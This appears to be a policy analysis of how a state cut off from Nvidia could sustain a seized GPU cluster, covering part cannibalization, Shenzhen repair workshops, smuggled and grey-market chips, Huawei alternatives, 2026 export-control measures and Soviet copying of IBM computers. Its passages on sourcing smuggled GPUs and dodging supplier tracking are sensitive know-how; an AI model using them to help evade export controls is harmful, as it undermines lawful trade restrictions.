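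Salvage makes less sense for cheap parts. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into equipment cannibalisation in the Royal Navy* (2017) cites a British analysis of 146 swaps on frigates, in half of which moving the part cost at least as much as the part was worth. Most cannibalized parts in the Royal Navy cost less than £5,000, whereas an H100 sold for $45,000 to $53,000 on the Chinese black market in 2025, according to TechSpot's *China sees surge in Nvidia AI chip repair businesses despite export bans*. Several days of work to save a GPU would therefore be worthwhile, but the same effort to save a fan would be a waste unless nobody could supply another.

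Swapping parts also causes damage. Mechanics often have to remove other parts to reach the one they want, and GAO gives the example of cockpit wiring that wears out because people keep disconnecting it to remove a gauge. In a server, the equivalents would be bent connector pins, scratched boards and badly fitted cold plates. But the host in the example could tolerate quite a lot of this damage. If technicians broke one in five of the GPUs they moved, it would still end up with about 940 whole nodes instead of 950.

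Inexperienced staff would increase this risk. The US Navy's inspector general found that mechanics sometimes swapped parts to find the faulty one, because they lacked training, test equipment or up-to-date manuals. A host that had just lost its foreign engineers would be tempted to do the same with GPUs. Each unnecessary swap would expose a healthy part to damage and might leave the real fault, such as a bad cable, unfixed.

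Military evidence suggests that the host would not be better off avoiding cannibalization. In 1987, the US Army made some helicopter units stop cannibalizing, and their readiness fell by more than 25 percent, then recovered when they started again. Hoover and colleagues calculate how much cannibalization a squadron needs to keep 60 percent of its aircraft fully ready. In their example, the squadron needs 6.8 swaps per 100 flight hours if new parts take five days to arrive. As the wait grows, this rises toward 12.5, at which point mechanics cannibalize every time the storeroom lacks a part. A host that can't order parts is at that limit from the start. The model assumes that a grounded aircraft always has the part that mechanics need, so it overstates how well cannibalization would work for the host.

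### When the donors have the same problem

Parts taken from dead machines are as old as the ones they replace. Diaz, Muñoz-Añasco and colleagues (2023), in *Simulation model for the study of maintenance actions in a homogeneous multi-unit system*, found that cannibalization could keep a fleet acceptably available when spares ran short. But they warn that it works less well if maintainers keep moving the same part or use parts near the end of their life. A donor GPU's age would hardly matter while the failure rate was steady, because a four-year-old GPU would be no more likely to fail than any other. Once GPUs began to wear out, each swap would keep a machine running for less time.

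Taking parts from other machines is nearly useless against a defect that every machine shares. In August 1999, Army mechanics found a cracked gear in the transmission of a Chinook helicopter, and the Army grounded the whole fleet until it could replace the gears. Gears from other Chinooks were no help because they were suspect too. Titan's weak resistors were a similar problem, but they failed gradually, so good cards remained available for years.

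Firmware could block some swaps. Phone makers sometimes program a part to work only in the phone it came with. It is unclear whether any parts in Nvidia's servers are locked this way, but the busy Chinese trade in repaired H100s and A100s suggests that locks don't prevent ordinary repairs. Mismatched firmware versions and licences tied to particular hardware are more likely nuisances. Such licences kept repaired servers out of the Korean cluster for hours. The host could avoid many version problems by putting every node on the same firmware before the cut-off.

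### China's repair workshops

The United States banned sales of the A100 and H100 to China in 2022, so Nvidia can't legally repair or replace those chips there. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report, says that about a dozen small independent companies offer repairs instead. It relies mainly on information from two of them in Shenzhen, China's electronics capital.

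One firm had repaired gaming GPUs for 15 years and began taking AI chips in late 2024. By July 2025 its owners had set up a separate company that repaired up to 500 Nvidia AI chips a month, charging 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per chip. It had a test room with space for 256 servers. The other firm had switched from renting out GPUs to repairing them the same year. It could repair up to 200 chips a month and charged about 10 percent of a GPU's original price.

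Nvidia replied that using restricted products without its approved hardware, software and support is "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". The economic claim is hard to believe, because the first firm's fee was 3 to 6 percent of the black-market price of another H100. Even if customers paid for failed repairs and only one in ten worked, repairing would be cheaper than buying. The technical claim is harder to judge, because neither firm gave a success rate or said how long repaired GPUs last. But customers were sending in hundreds of GPUs a month, which suggests that a fair number of repairs work.

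These firms also started with less than a host would have. Customers bring them GPUs with unknown histories from many different servers. A host would have thousands of identical boards, plenty of dead ones to practice on, a cluster for testing repairs, and perhaps a full record of each failure.

The host would be at a disadvantage because the GB300 is newer and more complex than the H100s and A100s that the Shenzhen firms mainly repaired. No independent workshop appears to have published results for GB200 or GB300 boards. Repair experience with the Blackwell generation is probably growing, since Chinese buyers were already turning to smuggled B200s in 2025 and some of those will have broken by now.

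### Faults a workshop can fix

The Chinese firms offer software tests, fan repairs, diagnosis and repair of circuit boards and GPU memory, and replacement of broken parts. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) reports that independent shops in China also salvage silicon components from the dead boards of banned GPUs and modify them by hand. So a working chip may be reusable after its board fails.

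The next table is a judgment based on how the parts are built and what these firms offer:

| Fault | Could a good local workshop fix it? |
|---|---|
| Worn fan or failed power supply | Yes, with an ordinary replacement |
| Failed resistor, capacitor or voltage regulator on the board | Often, with a new component or one from a dead board |
| Cracked solder or a damaged connector | Often, if the layers inside the board are intact |
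| Dead board under a healthy GPU | Sometimes, by moving the GPU to another board |
| Failed memory stack | Almost certainly not |
| Damaged circuits inside the GPU | No |

Memory is the biggest difference from gaming cards. A gaming card's memory chips are soldered to the board around the GPU, so a repairer can melt the solder and replace one. A data center GPU has its memory inside the same package as the processor, and replacing a memory stack would take the sort of equipment used in chip packaging plants. When Chinese firms advertise memory repairs on an H100, they may mean finding the fault, fixing the power supply to the memory or replacing the whole package. The Reuters report doesn't specify which.

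Moving a whole package is risky as well. Thousands of tiny solder joints connect it to the board, and all of them have to melt and set again without warping the package. On a GB300 board, a mistake could also ruin the other GPU and the CPU.

A workshop could fix anywhere from none to two-thirds of dead GPUs, judging by the six that Delta's operators replaced, which are a very small sample. It probably couldn't have fixed the memory errors in the two H100s. The four A100s that no longer started could have had either a bad component on the board, which a workshop could fix, or a dead chip, which it couldn't.

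On Titan, by contrast, the chips were sound and only the resistors on the cards had failed. Oak Ridge could get thousands of new cards, but a host cut off from its vendor would have much more reason to try repairing the old ones. Titan's failures peaked at about 360 a month, which is within the capacity that the larger Shenzhen firm claims.

### Five thousand dead GPUs a year

If a 100,000-GPU site lost 5 percent of its GPUs a year, about 5,000 would fail in the first year, or 417 a month. A single workshop like the larger one in Shenzhen could examine all of them, and one the size of the smaller firm could handle about half. At the larger workshop's highest price, the repairs would cost $14 million a year, which is very little for a site worth billions.

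The benefit depends on how many of the repairs work:

| Share of dead GPUs repaired | Net loss per year | Working GPUs after 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 77,000 |
| One-third | 3.3% | 84,000 |
| Two-thirds | 1.7% | 92,000 |

So a good workshop might save 7,000 to 15,000 GPUs over five years through repairs. Moving healthy GPUs between boards could save far more. It would raise the share of eight-GPU servers with all eight GPUs working after five years from 13 to 77 percent, without reviving any dead GPUs. The same workshop could do both, but it should start with the swaps.

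Industry sources in the Reuters report suggest that GPUs need repair much more often. They say an Nvidia GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs a repair, and that some in China have been running around the clock for years. If that were the average for a 100,000-GPU site, it would need roughly 1,700 to 4,200 repairs a month, enough to occupy three to eight of the larger Shenzhen workshops.

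Delta's operators replaced fewer than 1 percent of their GPUs a year, which is hard to reconcile with the figure from people in the repair business. Repairers mostly see GPUs that have broken, and their figure presumably includes fans and other small faults that Delta's staff wouldn't have counted. Smuggled GPUs may also get rougher treatment. But Delta's GPUs were busy less than half the time, and a host that ran its chips constantly might need more repairs than Delta did.

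A single workshop could not keep up with a wave of age-related failures. At Titan's peak failure rate, about 1,900 of 100,000 GPUs would fail each month. The host would have to choose which boards to repair first, and the best candidates would be GB300 boards with one GPU still working, since each successful repair would return two GPUs to service.

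## Replacement parts from the grey market and from China

The 100,000-GPU site in the last example would lose about 1,700 GPUs a year with a good repair workshop and 5,000 without one. The host could try to replace them through the grey market, which trades in genuine parts outside the maker's authorized channels. An H100 cost about $50,000 on the Chinese black market in 2025, and at that price 5,000 GPUs would cost about $250 million a year. If Stargate UAE's $30 billion per gigawatt is typical, a site this size would cost about $9 billion to build, so a Gulf state could easily afford the replacements.

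Finding the right parts would be harder. A host with GB300 racks would need whole compute trays, because H100s don't fit in those racks. It would need 1,250 new trays a year to keep the number of working GPUs constant, or about 4,600 to keep every tray fully working, because the year's 5,000 GPU failures would be spread across about that many of the 25,000 trays. The host could instead install H100 servers beside the racks, but it would need about 12,500 H100s a year to match the computing power of 5,000 GB300s, at a cost of roughly $600 million.

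### How many chips smugglers move

Grunewald and Fist's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives the best-known estimate of smuggling. It estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The host's 5,000 GPUs a year would be half the lowest figure but less than 4 percent of the middle one.

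The largest case under investigation involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* reports that Megaspeed obtained Nvidia processors worth as much as $2 billion. At the black-market price, that would buy around 40,000 H100s, enough to replace the example site's losses for eight years. American officials suspect that Megaspeed helped Chinese companies get around export controls, either by giving them remote access to the chips or sending the hardware to China. AFP's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation. No charges had been reported by November 11, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

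The difference between remote access and smuggling matters to a host because it needs hardware it can install. A data center company in Malaysia had reserved about 65 megawatts for Megaspeed. That would power roughly 40,000 H100s at 1.5 kilowatts each, so Megaspeed may have planned to run many of its GPUs there. But in late 2024, American inspectors reportedly found servers still in sealed crates when those servers were supposed to be running. The $2 billion is therefore an upper limit on what Megaspeed could have sent to China, and the real amount could be far lower.

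Megaspeed's buying also lasted only about two years. The company was founded in 2023, and the Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024. In June 2025 Nvidia put it on a "no sell" list, and around then Megaspeed dropped plans to buy another $3.2 billion of equipment. A host that relied on a similar supplier would probably have to find a new one at least once in five years. Since the host couldn't buy from authorized sellers itself, it would need companies willing to risk losing their own access to Nvidia.

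### Russia's servers

Russia has been in a similar position since 2022. Leave Russia lists an October 2024 headline about Russia acquiring Nvidia and AMD chips in Dell servers from India. That month, Bloomberg reported, based on trade records, that 1,111 of Dell's most advanced AI servers, worth about $300 million in total, were shipped to Russia between April and August. Each server can hold eight GPUs, so the shipments may have contained almost 8,900 GPUs, more than the example site would lose in a year and a half.

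The price comes to about $34,000 per GPU, including the rest of the server. An H100 alone cost more than that on the Chinese black market the following year, so Russian buyers don't seem to have paid an enormous premium.

These shipments were large enough for a big cluster, but a thousand servers could also have gone to a hundred buyers, ten each. Leave Russia's timeline includes an October 2023 headline about plans for H100 supercomputers that would rank among the world's top ten. Nothing public seems to confirm that Russia has finished one.

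The evidence from Russian server makers concerns single machines. In February 2026, www1.ru reported that YADRO had announced support for Nvidia's H200 and tested up to four H200s in one server. Nvidia introduced the H200 after leaving Russia, so YADRO presumably got its test chips through unofficial channels. Another company, Graviton, sells a server with Russian processors and room for eight GPUs. The specifications in Tom's Hardware's *Russian firm starts shipments of AI systems based on homegrown CPUs* point to a plug-in version of the H100, but it is unclear whether Graviton can supply any. Tom's Hardware also doubts that the GPUs would reach full speed without Nvidia's support.

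Russia's experience therefore suggests that a host could import thousands of GPUs in standard servers. It provides little evidence about whether the host could get parts for a 72-GPU rack. Russia also did most of this buying before the United States tightened enforcement in 2026.

### The tighter market of 2026

In July 2026, HostZealot's *Nvidia Halves Its List of Authorized Buyers in Asia to Combat Smuggling* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Nvidia had cut its list of trusted Asian buyers by more than half in recent months. It mainly removed neoclouds, young firms that buy GPUs and rent out computing power. To return, they must pass on-site inspections and a detailed review of who uses their machines. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Nvidia also told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue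 outside China.

The American government followed in November, after the Megaspeed affair had led Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to resign for less than two weeks. Its new rule requires export licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). Nvidia then told Dell, Supermicro and other server makers to stop shipping its chips to all of those countries except Brazil. The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026), which relays another Financial Times report, says it is unclear whether the halt is temporary. If Nvidia only needs time to arrange licences, shipments could resume fairly soon.

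The same rule could raise the prices a host would pay. It requires a licence for overseas data centers that supply Chinese companies with more than 12 million points of processing performance (Faisal 2026, *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*). An H100 counts for about 15,800 points, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Data centers already above it have until February 17, 2027 to comply. Chinese companies that lose their rented GPUs may try to buy smuggled ones, and the host would have to bid against them.

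Nvidia is also tracking more of the GPUs it has sold. On November 30, it said neoclouds outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Nvidia hasn't given a start date for the requirement, but the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs and can locate them to within about 20 miles at best, according to *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026). That isn't precise enough to identify a building, but it would show whether a GPU was in Malaysia or Abu Dhabi. A neocloud that resold its GPUs to the host would therefore be more likely to get caught and lose its supply.

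Congress may soon make tracking a legal requirement. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad. Two related bills would go further:

- **AI Overwatch Act.** It would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months.
- **MATCH Act.** It would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that China needs to make its own chips.

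None of the three measures was law on December 4, 2026. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach them to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico's report of his support on December 3.

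The Chip Security Act would take time to have an effect. The version that a House committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). It covers re-exports and transfers within foreign countries as well as exports, so it might also apply to second-hand GPUs. The semiconductor industry's trade association called the tracking measures "potentially infeasible", but Nvidia's representatives privately told one of the bill's sponsors that they could be done, according to *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026).

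It is unclear how much all this would reduce the supply. The smuggling of 2024 took place under weak enforcement, so it is a poor guide to what a host could buy in 2027. The trade hasn't stopped, though. Huang acknowledged at a Senate hearing on December 3 that people were still smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, and procurement records show that blacklisted Chinese universities have obtained them (Yang, *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, 2026). Cloud companies will also retire huge numbers of GPUs over the next few years, and some will end up with small resellers, which are harder to monitor than Nvidia's direct customers. The supply of older GPUs could therefore grow even as new ones become harder to get.

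### From flash drives to rack parts

The next table estimates the replacement parts a 100,000-GPU site would need each year. It uses Meta's rate for flash drives, Alibaba's for the network and the assumed 5 percent for GPUs. A site would need only some of these parts, because it would have one type of network and mostly one type of server.

| Part | Needed per year | Sources after a cut-off | Difficulty |
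|---|---|---|---|
| Flash drives | Up to about 460 | Many makers | Low |
| Transceivers | Under 1,400 | Mainly Chinese makers | Low, but prices may be high |
| Ethernet leaf switches | About 17 | Several makers, some Chinese | Low to moderate |
| InfiniBand switches | About 70 | Grey market | High, but the numbers are small |
| GPUs for standard servers | 5,000 | Grey market | Moderate for some, high for all |
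| GB300 compute trays | 1,250 to 4,600 | Grey market | Very high |
| NVLink switch trays and cable cartridges | Unknown | Grey market | Very high |

Ordinary server parts, such as fans and memory modules, would rarely be hard to get. GPUs for standard servers are harder to get, but thousands of companies own such servers, so there are many potential sellers. A host with eight-GPU servers could use these GPUs as spares if it found the right model. A host with GB300 racks could only add standard servers as separate clusters, which would help with inference but not with a training run across the racks.

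Rack-scale parts have far fewer potential sellers. A GB300 tray is useful only in a matching rack, and most owners of those racks still have support contracts. They return broken trays to the vendor, so the trays don't reach the second-hand market. This may change around 2030, when the first owners start replacing their racks, but by then a host that seized its cluster in 2026 would have gone years without new trays.

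The most dependable way to get spare trays would be to buy them normally before the cut-off. To keep 100,000 GPUs running for five years at a 5 percent annual failure rate, the host would need 25,000 spare GPUs. At the 0.8 percent annual replacement rate of Delta's H100s, it would need only 4,000. A host that didn't know the GB300's failure rate might reasonably buy a number in between.

### Parts and engineers from China

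China has a reason to help a state that has broken with Washington. Its government denounced the three chip bills in July 2026 as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Chinese companies could openly sell the host transceivers, Ethernet switches, power supplies and cooling equipment, though American pressure might make some of the larger ones hesitate.

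Nvidia GPUs would be harder for China to supply because it doesn't have enough of them itself. The United States has never allowed sales of GB300s there, and Nvidia has stopped selling China even the older H200, for which it had licences. Any GPUs that China gave the host would come from Chinese companies, which are short of computing power. China might accept giving up five thousand a year for an alliance with a Gulf state. But most of them would probably be H100s or other GPUs for standard servers, because Chinese buyers have mainly been able to get those.

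China's most useful contribution may be its engineers. Alibaba and ByteDance have run large Nvidia clusters, and the Shenzhen workshops have repaired many GPUs, but Chinese engineers have less experience with GB300 racks. Many of their companies have used advanced GPUs by renting them in other countries, where somebody else changed the trays. The engineers would probably be better at tuning a training run on the racks than at servicing them.

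Foreign administrators would also have access to everything on the cluster, including the host's models and its government's data. A host that seized the site to gain control over its AI might not want to give another foreign power this access. It could limit the Chinese engineers to advice and board repair, but then it would lose much of the benefit of their help.

### Replacing Nvidia with Huawei

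Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, sells complete systems with their own networking and software. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that one such system had about 1.7 times the computing power of a GB200 NVL72 but used 3.9 times as much electricity, or 2.3 times as much per unit of computing. A site with a fixed power supply would therefore lose more than half its computing power if it switched completely to the CloudMatrix. Huawei's newer chips may narrow that gap.

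Replacing 5,000 GPUs lost each year would take about 42 of these systems a year, with around 16,000 chips, while replacing all 100,000 would take more than 800 systems, with over 300,000 chips. In June 2025, an American export-control official told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. He had an interest in showing that the controls worked, and other estimates were higher. Even so, Huawei could replace a host's yearly losses much more easily than its whole cluster.

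Chinese AI companies would want the same chips as the host, which would limit the supply further, and the Chinese government would have to decide whom to supply first. HostZealot reports that the authorities ordered local manufacturers to triple their chip output by the end of 2026, but a shortage of lithography equipment, which prints the circuits on the silicon, is holding them back. That shortage could get worse if the MATCH Act passes.

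The host couldn't put Huawei chips in its Nvidia racks, and the chips can't run programs written for CUDA. PyTorch and vLLM have versions for Huawei's Ascend chips, so popular open-weight models should be fairly easy to move. Custom training software would take longer to move. The host could install Huawei systems one hall at a time, move inference to them first, and use the freed GB300 racks as spares for training. It would then rely on Huawei for parts, updates and engineers.

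## How the Soviet bloc copied and maintained Western computers

A host that didn't want to depend on smugglers or China could try to make replacement parts itself. Starting in the late 1960s, the Soviet Union and its allies built and maintained their own versions of American computers without the makers' help. They had far more engineers and factories than any Gulf state has now. If they couldn't make something as well as the Americans could, a host probably couldn't make the modern equivalent either, though it might be able to buy it.

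### Choosing IBM

In the mid-1960s, Soviet factories had 13 models of computer in or near production, and most couldn't run one another's programs. IBM had addressed that problem with System/360, a family of large computers announced in 1964 that could all run the same software. In January 1967, a Soviet commission recommended copying System/360's architecture, according to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*. An architecture is the set of instructions and data formats that programs rely on, so two computers can share one and have completely different circuits.

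British and West German companies offered similar machines, and some senior officials preferred these because the companies were willing to help. V.K. Levin, who led the first design study, writes in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)* that IBM's great advantage was its documentation. Ordinary Soviet bookshops already sold translated IBM manuals. The government chose IBM in December 1969, although Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, dates the decision at least five years earlier, based on a leak to the journal from a high official of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Some people may have decided long before the government did.

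The Soviet bloc copied IBM's computers mainly to use IBM's software. In 1969 the head of the commission, A.A. Dorodnitsyn, told officials that Soviet software was about where America's had been in 1960. A computer with IBM's architecture could run programs that IBM and its customers had spent years writing, even if it was slower than the original.

The USSR, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland shared the work through Comecon, the bloc's economic organization. They called the machines the ES series, for "Unified System", while Western analysts often called them Ryad. Soviet institutes in Minsk, Yerevan and Moscow each designed one of the first models, and East Germany designed the ES-1040. Bulgaria specialized in disk and tape drives, and Poland sold large numbers of printers. Hungary and Czechoslovakia built smaller computers that weren't fully compatible with the rest.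 The project involved 20,000 scientists and engineers and 300,000 technicians and workers at 70 plants.

### Manuals, chips and microcode

IBM's documents, some public and some confidential, helped the bloc more than IBM's hardware did, according to the CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980). The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977) says that the USSR secretly acquired an unknown number of System/360s in the mid-to-late 1960s, and Time reported that KGB agents had evidently taken one from West Germany. But in the second part of his essay, Levin recalls that programmers went to East Germany in 1970 to use an IBM computer, and that the project's lead institute did not start up its first System/360, a second-hand one, until 1971. Any stolen machines may have gone to other institutes.

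The manuals explained what each instruction should do, but Soviet engineers still needed circuits to carry them out. They copied a series of small Texas Instruments chips, each with up to about ten logic gates. Their first drawings were identical to the American ones, but one transistor in the basic circuit tends to switch off too slowly. American factories later fixed this by adding gold to exactly the right part of the chip, which Soviet factories probably couldn't do precisely enough. The Soviet engineers added an extra transistor instead. Their chip had the same pins as the original and, on paper, the same performance. Przhijalkovskiy, who wrote the museum's history and was the project's chief designer from 1977 to 1990, says it was only half as good.

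The engineers also had to rewrite IBM's microcode, the stored steps a computer follows to carry out each instruction. IBM had written it for circuits with different timing, so it was almost useless on Soviet machines. The Minsk team may have tried to use it anyway, and the first ES-1020s needed software corrections after delivery.

With new microcode that did the same job as IBM's, the bloc's computers could run much of IBM's system software, but Western experts judged that the bloc took about as long to adapt IBM's operating systems as IBM had taken to write them. The CIA blamed many small hardware differences, inexperience in testing large programs, and young programmers' dislike of such tedious work. The commands stayed in English, so some operators had to work with a dictionary beside them.

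East Germany copied more closely. Its engineers took IBM equipment apart, measured it and analyzed the circuits, and they also used some Western components. They needed at least 7,000 person-years to reach production prototypes of the ES-1040. The ES-1040 was probably the best of the early models. It ran an unmodified IBM operating system, and an American manufacturer that examined one reportedly found it highly reliable.

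The Moscow institute's ES-1050 shows the risk of learning from publications alone. Its designers used circuit boards with 12 layers, while American designers typically used no more than four for a similar number of chips. They had probably read enthusiastic Western articles about multilayer boards without learning that American engineers had become less keen on them because too many had manufacturing defects. The ES-1050's chips also ran very hot. Some ES-1050s barely worked, or didn't work at all, for long periods after installation.

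### Copies of DEC's smaller computers

In 1974 the Comecon countries extended the project to small computers and chose the PDP-11, from the American company Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), as their main model. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) reports that two Soviet versions, the SM-3 and SM-4, could run DEC's software without changes. Two other Soviet computers, the SM-1 and SM-2, followed a Hewlett-Packard design but couldn't run Hewlett-Packard's software, so their users gained much less from the copying.

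DEC introduced the more powerful VAX in 1978. In 1985 the CIA expected the first Soviet copy by the end of that year. It thought the VAX 11/750, whose processor took up four circuit boards, would be easier to copy than the 11/780, whose processor took up 23. The 11/750 may not have been easier, though, because a processor with fewer boards may have more of its design inside the chips, where the bloc was weakest. Copies of the VAX appeared later in the decade.

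### Years behind and machines built

The CIA's 1985 estimates compare the dates when American and Soviet customers first received equivalent products:

| Product | Soviet lag |
|---|---|
| Working memory chips | 3–5 years |
| Microprocessors | 4–6 years |
| Small computers, including PDP-11 copies | 4–6 years |
| Large computers in the ES series | 7–8 years |
| High-performance disk drives | About 10 years |
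| Magnetic tape drives | About 18 years |

For the large computers, the CIA would have added about four years to the lag to account for lower quality, smaller numbers and worse value for money. In 1980 it predicted that the bloc would fall steadily further behind, and that by the late 1980s the bloc would be using the equivalent of Western computers from the early 1970s. Measured by delivery dates, though, the second ES series lagged about as much as the first.

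Early production was far below plan. A senior planning official hinted in 1971 that 12,000 to 15,000 ES computers would be available by 1975, but the CIA estimated that the bloc built only about 1,700. Even that estimate was probably too high, because it attributed 1,370 to the USSR alone, while Przhijalkovskiy counts only 1,025 from the USSR and Bulgaria together. Output then rose to about 1,000 a year, and Przhijalkovskiy's total for the whole series is 16,919.

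The PDP-11 copies were scarce too. In 1979 the Soviet factories had trouble with reliability and hoped to make 1,000 small computers a year by 1982. DEC had almost 100,000 PDP-11s installed worldwide by the end of 1981.

Most of the early ES models also had only a quarter of their planned memory, and the ES-1030 ran at 60 to 70 percent of its planned speed.

### Disk drives, spare parts and service

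Many of the bloc's worst problems came from materials not usually thought of as computer technology. Przhijalkovskiy recalls that the chemical industry couldn't reliably supply the plastic that sealed the chips, so the chips often failed. Disk drives needed magnetic varnish, precision bearings and high-quality metal plates, all of which were in short supply. The drives also suffered from dust and from metal parts that expanded as the temperature changed. Bulgaria, the main supplier of the drives, bought many of its recording heads from the West.

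Buying a foreign factory didn't always help. A Japanese company built one in Yerevan to make memory from magnetically coated wire, and handed it over in December 1976. It could make 120 million bits a year, but in the first 18 months it produced fewer than 8 million, less than 5 percent of capacity. The CIA was told that this was because Soviet metals weren't good enough. But a plant that a French company helped build in Minsk made a million eight-layer circuit boards a year and supplied the whole ES project.

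Przhijalkovskiy considers the centralized system of training, testing and warranty repairs one of the main reasons for the computers' popularity, but the CIA describes very poor customer support, with bad installation and late maintenance. Both could be right, since the service may have been much better than Soviet computer users were used to and still much worse than IBM's. Levin, who defends the project, admits that reliability was far from satisfactory.

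Soviet organizations made up for some of this with extra people and spare equipment. They used two and a half to three times as many staff per computer as Western organizations did. Soviet long-range missiles carried three computers each, while American missiles carried one. Individual computers failed during test flights, but as of 1985 the CIA knew of no test that had failed as a result.

The service network collapsed after the Soviet Union broke up, so the 1990s are the closest match to the situation of a host cut off from its vendor. Przhijalkovskiy estimates that about 5,000 ES computers were still running in 1999, though nobody kept statistics by then. If most of them came from the 5,231 built between 1986 and 1990, they were about nine to 13 years old. About 2,000 users had replaced their worn-out disks with drives from personal computers. Disks had troubled the bloc more than any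 other part, but they became fairly easy to replace once users could buy them on an ordinary market. Another 1,500 users gave up their ES computers for cheap second-hand IBM machines.

These computers were much easier to repair than a GPU would be. Their circuits were spread over many boards of small chips, so a technician could replace a failed chip without replacing a whole processor.

### Was copying a mistake?

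Levin argues that the bloc adopted an international standard and designed its own machines to meet it, as several Western and Japanese companies also did, and he rejects the charge of "direct copying". *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978) calls the series effectively a reverse engineering of System/360, but also describes it as important to the bloc's technology and economy. By 1979 ES machines made up about 72 percent of Soviet computers. The most numerous earlier family, the Minsk, had reached 3,906 machines, less than a quarter of the eventual ES total. Users also got operating systems and programming languages that the bloc would otherwise have had to develop.

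The case against copying is that it tied the bloc to designs that were already old. Designers couldn't begin until IBM had published its work, and they then needed at least three years to develop an average computer. By then, its main components were out of date. As users accumulated IBM-compatible programs, it became harder to switch to a different design.

Copying also drew people and money away from Soviet designs. Goodman notes in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* that the USSR was one of about six countries that had built working electronic computers by the early 1950s. Bashir Rameev, who designed the Soviet Ural computers, left the copying project when it stayed with IBM's architecture. Malinovsky emphasizes the political and personal struggles behind the project in *Pioneers of Soviet Computing*, whereas Levin says they involved only a few people and did little to change the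 outcome.

Copying may have kept the bloc a few years behind IBM, but the bloc would probably have lagged with any architecture because its chips were much less advanced. Poland built an ES computer, the ES-1032, using original Texas Instruments chips and other improved parts. Its processor, memory and data channels fit into one cabinet, while comparable Soviet models with the same architecture needed three. The Soviet Elbrus, which didn't follow IBM, also ran into long delays.

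### Copying the parts of a GPU cluster

A host would need to copy much less than the Soviet bloc did, because it would already have complete, working machines. It would only need replacements for the parts that fail. It could also take originals apart and measure them, as the East Germans did, and order many of the copies from commercial factories abroad. This table is a judgment based on how the parts are made:

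| Part | Difficulty of copying | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Hoses, manifolds and busbars | Low | Choosing materials that don't leak or corrode |
| Power supplies | Low to moderate | Matching the rack's control signals |
| Simple circuit boards | Moderate | Tracing the layers and finding the same components |
| Cold plates | Moderate | Cutting and sealing very fine channels |
| NVLink cable cartridges | Moderate to high | Keeping thousands of fast signals clean |
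| Main GPU boards | High | Many precise layers, and no use without the chips |
| GPUs, switch chips and stacked memory | Out of reach | The factories and the experience to run them |

The circuits Soviet engineers copied were simple enough to redraw by hand when a factory couldn't make the American version. A GB300-class GPU has 208 billion transistors, laid out for the manufacturing process of one Taiwanese company, TSMC. Even with Nvidia's complete drawings, a host using a different factory would need engineers to redo most of the physical layout, and a less advanced factory would produce a bigger, slower chip that used more power.

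The factory itself is an even bigger obstacle. The machines that print the finest patterns on leading chips come from a single Dutch company, and the owner of one would still have to learn how to get good results from it. A leading chip goes through roughly a thousand manufacturing steps, and a serious mistake in any of them can ruin it. Suppose that each step goes right 99.9 percent of the time:

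0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If making a chip took 1,000 steps and each step succeeded 99.9 percent of the time, about 37 percent of the chips would work. At 99 percent per step, only about one in 23,000 would. Real factories can repair some faults and switch off damaged parts of a chip, but they still need very high precision at every step.

Factories reach that precision partly by making many chips. The CIA noted in 1985 that American manufacturers credited their high volumes for much of their success, because mass production let them quickly find which steps caused the most rejects. It suspected that the USSR made only a hundredth to a thousandth as many microprocessors as the non-communist world, and so learned more slowly. A host replacing 5,000 GPUs a year would learn even less. If every chip worked, those GPUs would require only about 160 wafers, the silicon disks on which chips are made. A large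 plant processes tens of thousands of wafers a month.

Stacked memory adds another difficulty. Each stack in a GB300 contains 12 memory chips, ground very thin and connected by thousands of tiny vertical wires. If each layer had a 95 percent chance of being good, only 54 percent of the stacks would work. Three companies, two South Korean and one American, make nearly all the world's supply. Chinese manufacturers, supported by a large electronics industry, are trying to catch up.

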